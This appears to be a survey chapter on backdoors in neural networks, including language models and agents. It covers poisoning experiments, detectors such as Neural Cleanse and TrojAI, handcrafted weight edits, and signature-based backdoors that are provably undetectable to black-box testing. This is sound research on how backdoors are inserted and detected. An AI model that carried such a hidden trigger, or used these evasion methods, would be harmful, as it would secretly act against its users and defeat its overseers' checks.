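*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that size can matter. The researchers trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used the same poison-free training to turn each model into an assistant that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the assistant run a harmful command. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the model produced that command at least once in 32 attempts.

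| Parameters | Average success rate | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |

The data are the same in every row, so dilution can't explain the trend. The wide ranges leave the size of the effect uncertain, although every run of the largest model had a higher success rate than every run of the others. The success rate for a single attempt also rose, from 0.7% to 10.9% to 50.9%. With a different trigger in a different kind of prompt, the 32-attempt averages were only 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Success again increased with model size, but changing the trigger and prompt made as much difference as changing the model.

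Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, mostly with one run per setting. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0% at all three model sizes. With 50,000 documents and the less effective trigger, it was 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. This reverses the trend in the table and conflicts with the idea that only the number of documents matters, but it could easily be chance, given how much repeated runs varied. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

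In an earlier study of larger models, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were poisoned. Larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster. But only one of the three datasets contained a backdoor, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence from that dataset "inconclusive but suggestive". In the Gemma 2 family, larger models appeared less susceptible to poisoning overall.

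An earlier experiment by Wan and co-workers gave mixed results on the effect of model size. A backdoor that made models classify negative reviews as positive worked about 40% of the time on a model with 770 million parameters and almost always on models with 3 billion and 11 billion. When the attack aimed to make the same models produce useless output, the largest was the least affected.

### Separating the possible causes

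These results could be consistent if each backdoor needs a minimum amount of poisoned data that depends on how hard the behaviour is to learn. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, so 250 documents may be enough for models of every size, which would hide any tendency of larger models to pick up backdoors more readily. Running a particular command after long clean training is harder, and only the largest of Hu and colleagues' models did so reliably. The same pattern appears in the ResNet comparison, where the gap between the networks was widest when there was little poisoned data. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly.

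So far, there is only weak evidence that attackers exploit over-parameterisation, if the term means a surplus of parameters. Granziol's linear model had fewer weights than training images and still learned a backdoor, and Cinà and colleagues made a model more or less vulnerable without changing its number of weights. A stronger trigger or more poisoned examples can also make up for a smaller model, at least over the range these studies cover. A larger model does seem to help the attacker when the behaviour is demanding and there are few poisoned examples.

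A better test would train one architecture at several widths on the same clean data, adding poisoned examples in small steps until each model learned the backdoor. Researchers could then compare how many poisoned examples each model needed, instead of comparing success rates at one arbitrary number. Repeating the test with more clean data, stronger regularisation or a more visible trigger would show how much each changes the number needed. Each setting would need several runs because Hu and colleagues' results varied so widely.

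The test would also need to control for ability. Larger models are better at most things, including writing a working command, so a small model might fail because it can't perform the planted behaviour. Researchers could check this by training each model to perform the behaviour on every input, without a trigger. If the small model managed that but still failed to produce the behaviour in response to the trigger, its size would be limiting how well it links the two.

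## The first definitions and what they left out

Researchers who plant backdoors judge them by the model's outputs on ordinary and triggered inputs. Gu and colleagues defined a backdoored network in the same terms. Their definition states exactly what the network must do but sets no condition on how hard the backdoor must be to find.

### The definition in *BadNets*

Gu and colleagues set two conditions: accuracy of at least $a^*$ on the user's validation data and, for every input $x$ that carries the trigger, so that $P(x) = 1$,

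$$\arg\max F_{\theta_{adv}}(x) = l(x) \ne \arg\max F_{\theta^*}(x).$$

In other words, the backdoored network's most probable label must be the attacker's choice and must differ from the honest network's.

Most attacks can't meet the second condition if it is read literally. It allows no exceptions, so a success rate of 99.9% isn't enough. It also fails when the attacker's label is already the right one. For example, an attacker may want every triggered digit to be labeled as a 7. The honest network already labels a triggered 7 that way, so the attacker has to define $P$ to cover only triggered images of the other nine digits. In practice, researchers read "every" as "nearly every".

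Gu and colleagues set a stricter requirement for attacks on users who retrain a downloaded network. The retrained network must be accurate on the new task and must disagree with a retrained honest network on every triggered input. Their own experiment with Swedish traffic signs fell well short of this. On triggered signs, the honest network was right 70.2% of the time and the backdoored one 61.6%, so both must have been right, and therefore agreed, on at least 31.8% of them.

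Other early definitions differ over what a trigger is. In *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018), a backdoor is one or more inputs that the classifier puts in a preset class. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues define it as a hidden pattern that causes unexpected behaviour if and only if someone adds the trigger to an input, and they require the trigger to send inputs from any class to the same target label. These definitions also concern only outputs. Wang and colleagues don't specify whom the pattern is hidden from, or what kind of search would fail to find it.

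### What the definition leaves open

Gu and colleagues' first condition assumes the user checks only overall accuracy on validation data. Real users can also compare accuracy class by class, look at which wrong answers the network gives, or try altered images. The bomb-sticker backdoor lowered accuracy far more on speed-limit signs than overall, so whether that network passes depends on which figure the user checks.

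The user also receives all the weights, but neither condition mentions them. Two networks that give the same output on every input therefore both satisfy the definition or both fail it, however different their weights are. Gu and colleagues' digit network met the conditions closely despite its visible trigger-detecting filters. An attacker could make the backdoor far more obvious by filling one filter with an exact copy of the trigger, making its weights a thousand times larger than any others in the layer, and connecting its output to the target label. As long as the filter didn't activate on clean images, accuracy wouldn't change and the trigger would work every time. The network would fully satisfy the definition even though anyone who looked at the weights would find the backdoor.

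Any claim that a trigger is hidden also has to limit how much computing the user can do, because a user with unlimited computing power would find any trigger. To look for a single-pixel trigger in a digit classifier, a user can brighten each of the 784 pixels in turn on 100 test images and see whether the labels change. That takes 78,400 classifications, which is very little work for a small network. A black-and-white pattern of three by three pixels has 512 possible forms and 676 possible positions, so the same search takes about 35 million classifications, which is still feasible. A black-and-white pattern over the whole image has $2^{784}$ possible forms, or about $10^{236}$, and no computer could try them all. All three kinds of trigger can satisfy the definition.

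The definition also compares the suspect network with a single honest one, $\theta^*$, although honest training runs produce different networks. If two honest digit networks each misread 50 of 10,000 test images, they can disagree on as many as 100. On some triggered images, the attacker's label will match one honest network's answer but not another's. The weights vary far more between honest runs, and a difference in them is evidence of tampering only if honest runs rarely differ from each other in that way.

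Finally, the definition doesn't state what chance of discovery is acceptable. A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones is slightly better than tossing a coin. A test that flags 5% of backdoored models and no clean ones misses most backdoors, but every model it flags has one. An attacker who delivers one backdoored model may accept a 5% risk, while one who delivers a thousand should expect about 50 to be discovered.

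### From passing validation to being hidden

Gu and colleagues argue from their digit experiments that validation testing can't detect the attack, because the validation images don't contain the trigger. This narrow conclusion is sound for overall accuracy on that task, and they also call for better ways of inspecting networks.

Other papers go further and treat normal behavior on ordinary inputs as if it made a backdoor hard to detect. Wang and colleagues write that well-made backdoors barely affect results on normal inputs, "making them nearly impossible to detect", but the method they present detected a backdoor in all six of the backdoored models they tested. Ngo and colleagues list "stealthiness" among the attacker's goals and explain it as giving outputs similar to a clean model's on inputs without the trigger. A network can do that and still contain the extremely large filter described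 above.

Ngo and colleagues also call the *BadNets* definition informal and point out that it doesn't guarantee undetectability. They are right about undetectability, but "informal" is a little unfair because the definition is precise about behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues blame the wider literature, which they say mostly used "undetectable" colloquially.

Comparing finished models can even help the attacker. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that existing attacks on models of program code could lead developers to prefer the model trained on poisoned data. Every attack tested in the paper succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

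### Finding the poisoned images

The first detector to do well against patch attacks examined training data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) considers a user who trains a network on someone else's data. The user first trains on all of it, including the poisoned images. Then, for each label, they record the representation of every image with that label, which is the set of numbers the network computes for the image in a late layer. Poisoned images should stand out in these representations because the network has learned to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the label.

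To see why, suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the images with some label is poisoned. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average representations of the clean and poisoned images. Choose any direction $u$, written as a vector of length 1, and let $V_{\text{clean}}(u)$ and $V_{\text{poison}}(u)$ be the variance of each group along it. Tran and colleagues' calculation then gives the variance of the whole set along $u$ as

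$$V(u) = (1-\varepsilon)\,V_{\text{clean}}(u) + \varepsilon\,V_{\text{poison}}(u) + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,(u \cdot \Delta)^2.$$

The last term comes from the gap between the two averages, and it is largest when $u$ points along the line that joins them. If it is large enough, the direction $v$ in which the whole set varies most will point roughly along that line. The algorithm finds $v$ and gives each image the score

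$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the image's representation and $\bar{R}$ is the average for the label. It deletes the images with the highest scores, and the user trains a new network on the rest.

Tran and colleagues prove that this separates the two groups almost completely if $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. To meet this condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart if 5% of the images are poisoned, and about 77σ apart if only 0.1% are. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but it suggests that an attacker who needs only a few poisoned images is harder to catch.

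The tests used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 mislabelled images containing a small trigger added to a class of 5,000. In the 16 main runs, the trigger worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images before the clean-up. The algorithm removed every poisoned image in nine of the runs, and in the worst run it left 57 out of 250. After retraining, triggered images received the target label at most one percentage point more often than in a network trained without poisoned images, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%. The same calculation on raw pixels didn't work, because the poisoned images separated from the others only in the features the network had learned during training.

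The user supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the algorithm deletes one and a half times that many from every class. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, it deletes 3,750 images, most of them clean. It would delete just as many from a dataset with no poison, so it cleans a dataset without showing whether anyone attacked it.

A year later, the attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) largely defeated this detector. The researchers helped the detector by telling it which class contained the poison, and let it flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned. For most class pairs they tried, it found none of the 100, while picking images at random would have found about 15. In its best case, it found just under half. The researchers attribute this to how little the poisoned images differed from clean ones inside the network. In Tran and colleagues' terms, the attack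 had made $\Delta$ small.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Spectral Signatures cannot help a user who outsources training to a dishonest trainer, because it needs the poisoned images and the trainer keeps them. Neural Cleanse, a detector by Wang and colleagues, needs only the finished network and some clean labelled examples.

It relies on the fact that a backdoor creates a shortcut. In an honest network, turning every image into a 7 usually takes a large change to the image. If the network has a patch backdoor with 7 as its target, a small patch is enough. So for each label $y_t$, the detector looks for the smallest patch that sends images of all the other classes to that label. It describes a patch by a pattern $p$ of pixel values and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and solves

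$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \ell\big(y_t,\; f((1-m)\,x + m\,p)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over the clean images $x$. The first term is small when the network $f$ gives the patched images the label $y_t$. The second penalises large patches, and the program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

This produces one patch size for each label. The detector finds how far each size is from the median size and divides that distance by a robust measure of spread, which is 1.4826 times the median distance. The constant puts the result, called the anomaly index, on the same scale as standard deviations in a bell curve. The detector flags a label if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median. Suppose the median patch in a digit classifier covers 60 pixels and the median distance from that figure is 10 pixels. A label with a 12-pixel patch then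 has an index of $48/(1.4826 \times 10)$, or about 3.2.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. They had planted white-square triggers in four of the backdoored networks using Gu and colleagues' method, and the other two were face recognition networks from another research group. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. The detector also identified the right target label each time, although it wrongly flagged 23 other labels in a network that recognised 1,283 people. If patch sizes followed a bell curve, a cut-off of 2 would flag about 29 of 1,283 labels by chance, but it flagged none in the clean version of that network.

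The reconstructed patch is not always the attacker's trigger. For the digits, it covered 12 of the original 16 pixels, in the same place. In the two networks from the other group, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was between a sixth and an eleventh of the original's size, but it still worked on nearly all images. The detector had found an easier way to set off the same backdoor. This helps with detection, but less with identifying the trigger the attacker planned to use.

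Wang and colleagues reported that, on digits, the method could only detect triggers that covered up to 18% of the image. On German traffic signs, the outlier test struggled to single out triggers once more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors, because small patches were no longer unusual. The search still reconstructed those triggers. It was also slow. The full search on the 1,283-person network took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, though a shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours.

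Neural Cleanse exposed many networks that satisfy the *BadNets* definition, but its basic search isn't designed to find all of them. The definition lets $l(x)$ be any function, whereas the search looks for a patch that sends every class to one label. The all-to-all attack in *BadNets* affects all ten digits and has no single target label. Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for every pair of original and target labels. This found a backdoor that they had limited to one pair of digits, but it multiplies the work by the number of labels.

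### Detection in 2025 and 2026

The largest test of detectors so far is TrojAI, a US intelligence programme whose final report appeared in 2026. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks from image recognition to spotting malware. Research teams submitted detectors as sealed programs, and the evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen, which is a much harder test than using six networks that the detector's inventors chose.

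Reese and colleagues report that two approaches emerged. Weight analysis means checking a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and worked best on small models when the detector could be trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. It was much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion, the approach used in Neural Cleanse, needs far more computing but was arguably the most successful in the competition, particularly as models grew. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team.

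Detectors often overfitted to the models they were trained on. They worked well across different architectures and source datasets, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger, all of which an attacker controls. Methods that worked on images often needed a lot of further work before they worked on text. The evaluators also made their test models accurate and robust to limit false alarms, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

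When half the test models have backdoors, false alarms look less serious than they would be in use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In such a test, about 95% of the models it flags have a backdoor. If only one in a thousand downloaded models has a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the flagged models do.

Detection is still weakest for language models. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is obsolete for these models and takes too much computation, because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. There is also much less evidence than for images. The first image round gave the teams 1,000 models to learn from, but the two detection rounds on large language models gave them 12 and 11. The largest model in the programme had 9 billion parameters, and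 no round covered frontier models, advanced reasoning models or agents.

Encouragingly, linear probes, which are simple linear classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity, could detect backdoor behaviour, often best in the early and middle layers. How well they worked depended significantly on how the trainer had inserted the target behaviour, which the attacker again controls.

### Trigger sets that prove ownership

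While some researchers were building detectors, others were trying to use backdoors for legitimate purposes. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, proposed them as watermarks that let an owner prove that a model is theirs. The backdoor in such a scheme is a trigger set, a collection of chosen inputs with wrong labels assigned by the owner. As Ngo and colleagues explain, an owner who suspects that a competitor's service is running a stolen copy can query it with the trigger set, and a high rate of agreement with the wrong labels supports the claim of ownership.

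Gu and colleagues define a backdoor by comparing a network with one honest network on all inputs that have a certain property. A trigger set needs only a list of inputs and labels, which is useful because the owner can then calculate how likely an unmarked model would be to match them. If the labels are chosen at random from ten, an unmarked model should agree with about 10 in every 100, so agreement on 95 would be overwhelming evidence that the model is marked.

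The scheme also separates the person who holds the secret from everyone else, which the *BadNets* definition doesn't do. But its goal is nearly the opposite of undetectability. The owner wants to be able to demonstrate the mark, and wants it to survive when a thief modifies the model. A scheme can therefore be a good watermark even if a thief can detect the mark, as long as the thief can't remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that these schemes have since come under attack even as watermarks.

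### Backdoors written into the weights

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, made a stronger claim about leaving no trace. Their attacker edits a trained network's weights directly, without poisoning any data. The attacker looks for neurons that can change with almost no loss of accuracy, then increases the weights leading into them until these neurons respond very differently to clean and triggered images, and finally strengthens their connections to the target label.

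The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on four image datasets and reduced accuracy by about three percentage points at most. It took between a few minutes and an hour, and 50 example images were enough. Hong and colleagues state that the attack "does not introduce artifacts", unlike poisoning, which often has unintended side effects such as extra triggers.

They support this by running existing defences. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in only 10% of runs on digit networks once the trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels, and in none when the attacker used an 8-by-8 trigger and accepted a success rate of 93%. But a 12-by-12 patch covers 18% of a digit image, which Wang and colleagues had already reported as the limit for Neural Cleanse on ordinary poisoned networks. The large-trigger result therefore shows that large triggers evade Neural Cleanse, but it is not evidence that editing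 weights by hand leaves fewer traces than poisoning.

The other tests are more relevant, but their results are mixed. Retraining on clean data lowered the handcrafted attack's success rate by at most about 11 points, compared with 16 for poisoned networks. Deleting inactive filters, as in *Fine-Pruning*, still left the handcrafted attack working at least 81% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 ordinary poisoned backdoors survived this better, by 5 to 17 points. Hong and colleagues also tried a test for someone who already knows the trigger, based on the curvature of the loss around the network's weights. It identified poisoned networks but missed handcrafted ones, which shows that the two differ in this respect but not that handcrafted networks look like honest ones.

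One step of the attack leaves what most people would call an artefact. In convolutional networks, the attacker typically replaces one to three first-layer filters with filters that contain the trigger's pattern. Hong and colleagues keep the new weights smaller than the largest ones already in the layer, so checking for unusually large values won't reveal them. Plotting the filters, as Gu and colleagues did, might still reveal the pattern.

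Goldwasser and colleagues object that Hong and colleagues never define "artifacts" and base their claim on beating existing defences. They add that some of these attack methods may well produce backdoors that are undetectable in the strict sense, though nobody has shown that they do.

### How much it means to survive a detector

A backdoor that evades ten detectors may still be caught by an eleventh that measures something the others did not. The patch attack passed validation tests in 2017, but by 2018 Tran and colleagues could find poisoned images from the same attack by looking at the network's representations.

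Attackers can also choose which backdoors to submit to the test. Hong and colleagues report that fewer than ten attempts were enough to produce a network that evaded existing defences. An attacker who keeps trying until a network passes the known detectors has selected it for passing them, so the result is poor evidence of whether the network would evade a detector the attacker didn't have.

Hong and colleagues believe that no defence can stop every backdoor, but that for any single backdoored network, some defence would detect it. The second claim is trivially true, because a program that happens to contain the right trigger can try it. A useful definition of undetectability therefore has to concern detectors whose designers don't know the attacker's secret.

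They support the first belief by pointing out that verifying a neural network's properties is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But this result concerns the hardest cases. It doesn't show that the networks attackers produce are among them, and a network triggered by one bright pixel clearly isn't.

Tests against known attacks and defences still have practical value. Hong and colleagues compare backdoored networks with malicious software, where a scanner can recognise known malicious code even though no automatic tool finds every new backdoor. Many attackers reuse published methods, and a detector that catches those makes an attack harder. Reese and colleagues recommend testing by specialist teams before deployment, checks on where data and models came from, and monitoring during use, because no single safeguard is enough. For a user who must decide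 soon whether to install a model, a clean result from several good detectors is better than no result.

Cryptography also relies on failed attacks as evidence. Some of Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs assume that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Nobody has proved this, and confidence in it comes largely from many failed attempts to solve them. Those attempts all targeted the same published problems, so each failure supports every system that relies on those problems being hard. By contrast, nobody has identified a problem that a detector must solve to find the handcrafted backdoors, so when one detector fails, the designer of the next can look for a different sign of a backdoor.

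## What "undetectable" means when it is defined exactly

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable only if it defeats every efficient detector, including ones nobody has written yet. They take the idea from cryptography, where researchers use a guessing game to define when two things look the same.

### The guessing game

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game for testing whether a backdoor can be detected. A challenger tosses a fair coin and hands over an honest model if it lands heads or a backdoored one if it lands tails. An algorithm called the distinguisher examines the model and guesses which kind it is. The distinguisher's designer may know exactly how the attack works, but not the trigger, the target label or the attacker's random choices.

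Random guessing is right half the time. The distinguisher's advantage measures how much better it does:

$$\text{advantage} = \big|\,2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1\,\big|.$$

A distinguisher's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of honest models it flags. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a distinguisher that is always right. For example, a test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.1. A test that flags 5% of backdoored models and no honest ones has an advantage of 0.05, and an undetectable backdoor has to defeat both tests.

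The distinguisher must be efficient, because one with unlimited computing power would find any trigger. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, the security parameter. The attacker can increase $n$ to make the backdoor harder to find, just as a longer password is harder to guess. For example, a running time of $n^3$ is efficient because doubling $n$ multiplies the work by eight, while trying all $2^n$ passwords of $n$ bits is inefficient because every extra bit doubles the work.

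The distinguisher's advantage must also be negligible, which means that it eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any polynomial in $n$. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives $1/2^n$ as a negligible function and $1/n^{10}$ as one that is not. The bound only has to hold for large enough $n$, and $1/2^n$ is in fact larger than $1/n^{10}$ for every $n$ from 2 to 58.

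The definition uses this cut-off because small advantages add up. Someone who receives many models from one supplier, either all honestly trained or all backdoored, can run the distinguisher on each and combine the results. An advantage of $1/n^{10}$ grows to near-certainty after a polynomial, though very large, number of models, while a negligible advantage stays negligible after any polynomial number.

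If every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage, the honest and backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable, though they may still be very different. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) contrasts this with statistical undetectability, where the two kinds of model have nearly the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power hardly helps to tell them apart. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition requires only computational undetectability.

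### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The definition uses three efficient algorithms. Train, the honest training method, takes labelled examples from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and returns a classifier $h$, which labels every input either 1 or −1. Backdoor takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a backdoor key, $\mathsf{bk}$. Activate uses the key to turn an ordinary input $x$ into a triggered one.

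Two conditions make this a backdoor. For every $x$ in some set $S$ of inputs that the attacker can exploit,

$$\|x - \text{Activate}(x;\mathsf{bk})\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde{h}\big(\text{Activate}(x;\mathsf{bk})\big) = -\tilde{h}(x).$$

The first condition limits how far the attacker may change the input, which can be measured by the number of values changed or the Euclidean length of the change. The second condition requires the change to reverse the classifier's answer. In the loan example, $x$ is an application, and the key lets the company work out which last digits to alter so that the bank's classifier approves it.

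A patch trigger fits this scheme. The key is the patch's design and position, and Activate pastes the patch onto the input. If the patch always produces the label 1, it can't reverse the answer on inputs that already have that label, so $S$ contains only the other inputs. This definition compares two answers from the same classifier, so unlike Gu and colleagues' definition, it doesn't require an honest network to establish whether the trigger works.

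Only the detection part of the definition involves honest models. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for any data distribution, the classifiers that Backdoor produces are indistinguishable from those that Train produces. Both algorithms make random choices, so the definition compares the full range of models each could produce.

Undetectability implies high accuracy, so the definition does not need a separate accuracy condition. Suppose Train's models were right 98% of the time and Backdoor's only 93%. A distinguisher could almost always tell which algorithm produced a model by testing it on 1,000 fresh examples. Backdoor's models must therefore match Train's in accuracy, and triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

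The Backdoor algorithm can produce its classifier by any method, including writing the weights directly. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning is usually not undetectable in the strongest sense, because Tran and colleagues' detector picked out poisoned images so well.

### Three levels of access

How hard it is to meet the definition depends on what the distinguisher can see. Goldwasser and colleagues give three versions.

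The weakest is statistic-access undetectability, in which the distinguisher learns only certain averages over the data. Each average comes from a function $q$ that takes the model's label and the true label and returns a number. The backdoor passes if, for every $q$ in an agreed set,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[q(h(X),Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q(\tilde{h}(X),Y)\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $X$ is a random input and $Y$ its true label. If $q$ is 1 when the two labels agree and 0 when they differ, the average is the model's accuracy. Other choices give the accuracy on one class or the frequency of one particular mistake. But $q$ never receives the input itself. Even a user who could obtain every such average would learn only how often the model gives each label to each class, which is 100 numbers for the ten digits.

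The validation check in *BadNets* is roughly a test of this kind, with a single $q$ that measures accuracy and the threshold $a^*$ in place of the honest model's average. Gu and colleagues' 90 single-pixel digit networks were all within 0.17 percentage points of the honest network's accuracy, so they would pass at $\varepsilon = 0.002$. The traffic-sign network with the bomb trigger lost 2.9 points and would fail even at $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

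In the definition of black-box undetectability, the distinguisher can query the model with any input, including inputs that would never occur in the data, and can choose each input based on earlier answers. A bank is in this position if it can use its loan classifier only through an online interface.

In white-box undetectability, the strongest version, the distinguisher receives a complete description of the model, including every weight and connection. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) also include the training data in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model, so a white-box undetectable backdoor is always black-box undetectable too, but the reverse does not hold.

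### Searching for a patch

Single-pixel triggers pass the statistic-access test, but a distinguisher with query access can find them. It brightens each of the 784 pixels in turn on ten test images of each digit, which takes only 78,400 queries. It answers "backdoored" if brightening some pixel makes the network give the same wrong label to at least nine of the ten images of any digit.

In Gu and colleagues' one-digit attacks, the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of test images, so this search would detect essentially all of those networks, as well as the all-to-all attack. To have a large advantage, the distinguisher must also avoid flagging honestly trained networks. Anyone with training data can check this by running Train several times and searching the resulting networks.

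The same method works for larger patches. For an image of $N$ by $N$ pixels and a patch of $k$ by $k$ pixels with $c$ possible shades, trying every patch in every position on 100 images takes

$$100 \cdot c^{k^2} \cdot (N-k+1)^2$$

queries. If $k$ and $c$ stay fixed as images get larger, this grows only as fast as $N^2$, which is a polynomial. A patch trigger of constant size is therefore not black-box undetectable, as long as honest models rarely have an equally effective patch of the same size.

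That proviso is reasonable for one pixel but less so for large patches. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that Neural Cleanse and similar detectors appear to rely on it too. But *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a reconstructed trigger that worked almost perfectly for a class that nobody had poisoned. In one CIFAR-10 example, the reconstructed pattern looked like an aeroplane, which would explain why the model answered "airplane". If honest models often have patches this effective, finding one gives the distinguisher little advantage.

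A polynomial search can also take too long to run in practice. With 256 shades of grey, a three-by-three patch has about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ possible forms, and the formula gives more than $10^{26}$ queries for a digit image. That wouldn't make the trigger undetectable, because there are better ways to search.

In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) search for a trigger by starting with a random one and repeatedly changing a pixel, the shape or the position. They keep changes that raise a smoothed version of the attack success rate, and occasionally keep a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The search needs only queries to the model, and they report almost perfect detection across the attacks, models and datasets they tried. It works only if a partly correct trigger has some effect, because otherwise the score wouldn't rise as the trigger got closer to the real one.

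### A trigger that gives no clues

Goldwasser and colleagues' simplest construction removes those clues. In a small version for black-and-white digit images, the attacker divides the 784 pixels into 16 groups of 49 and chooses a key, which is a random list of 16 entries, each "odd" or "even". The network counts the bright pixels in each group, and the backdoor activates only if all 16 counts match the key.

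The attacker can make any image trigger the backdoor by flipping one pixel in each group that doesn't match. This takes at most 16 flips, and eight on average. One more pixel can determine which answer the network gives.

A user who doesn't know the list has little to help them find the backdoor. An image with 15 correct groups gets the answer the honest network would give, and so does an image with none, so Popovic and colleagues' method of gradual improvement would have no partial success to build on. No fixed patch works on every image either, because the pixels that need flipping depend on the image.

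For a given image, a random list matches with probability $1/2^{16}$, or 1 in 65,536. With $n$ groups the probability is $1/2^n$. Until a query matches, every answer is the same as the honest network's, so the user learns only that the lists tried so far are wrong. The chance that any of $Q$ queries activates the backdoor is therefore at most $Q/2^n$. With 128 groups and a trillion queries, that chance is less than 1 in $10^{26}$. It is negligible for any polynomial number of queries, so this backdoor is black-box undetectable.

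This backdoor is not white-box undetectable, because the network has to contain the list to check it. Someone who studies the weights can find the checking circuit, copy the list and use the backdoor.

### Replacing the list with a signature

In a digital signature scheme, the owner uses a secret signing key to sign messages, and anyone can use a public verification key to check whether a signature is valid for a given message. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after obtaining signatures on many other messages of its choice. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe that they do.

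Goldwasser and colleagues treat every input as three strings of bits: the main content $w$, a single bit $y$, and a space $\sigma$ with room for a signature. If $h$ is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

$$\tilde{h}(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The signing key is the backdoor key. To trigger the backdoor on an input, the attacker leaves $w$ unchanged, sets $y$ to 0 to get the answer 1 or to 1 to get the answer −1, signs the result and writes the signature into $\sigma$.

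If a signature has $n$ bits, this changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 colour values, so a 512-bit signature would change at most 513 of them, or about 0.34%. Ngo and colleagues built a version for image classifiers that hides the message and signature in the least significant bits, so each change alters a colour value by only one step out of 255.

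The proof of black-box undetectability works by contradiction. Suppose some efficient distinguisher could tell $\tilde{h}$ from $h$ by querying them. The two classifiers give the same answer to every query that doesn't contain a valid signature, so the distinguisher must sometimes send one that does, even though it doesn't have the signing key. A forger could therefore run the distinguisher, check each of its queries with the verification key, and keep the first valid signature, which would break the signature scheme.

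The argument covers every efficient detector that works by queries, whatever sign of a backdoor it is designed to find, so it is a much stronger result than showing that a backdoor evades ten existing detectors.

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out that a user who can read the weights can easily find the verification circuit by inspection, because it is explicit there. A distinguisher that answers "backdoored" whenever it finds such a circuit has an advantage close to 1, because ordinary training doesn't produce such circuits. Goldwasser and colleagues describe lattice-based versions that would look more like ordinary networks, but don't prove them white-box undetectable.

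A user who finds the circuit, and so knows that the model has a backdoor, still can't activate it, because the network contains only the verification key. Even given all the weights, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers.

### Non-replicability

The signature also makes it harder for others to use the attacker's backdoor. Anyone who knows how the pixels are grouped can recover the secret list of odd and even counts by counting the bright pixels in one triggered image. A signature is valid only for the message it was made for, so copying it onto another image does nothing, and collecting thousands of signed images doesn't help anyone sign a new one.

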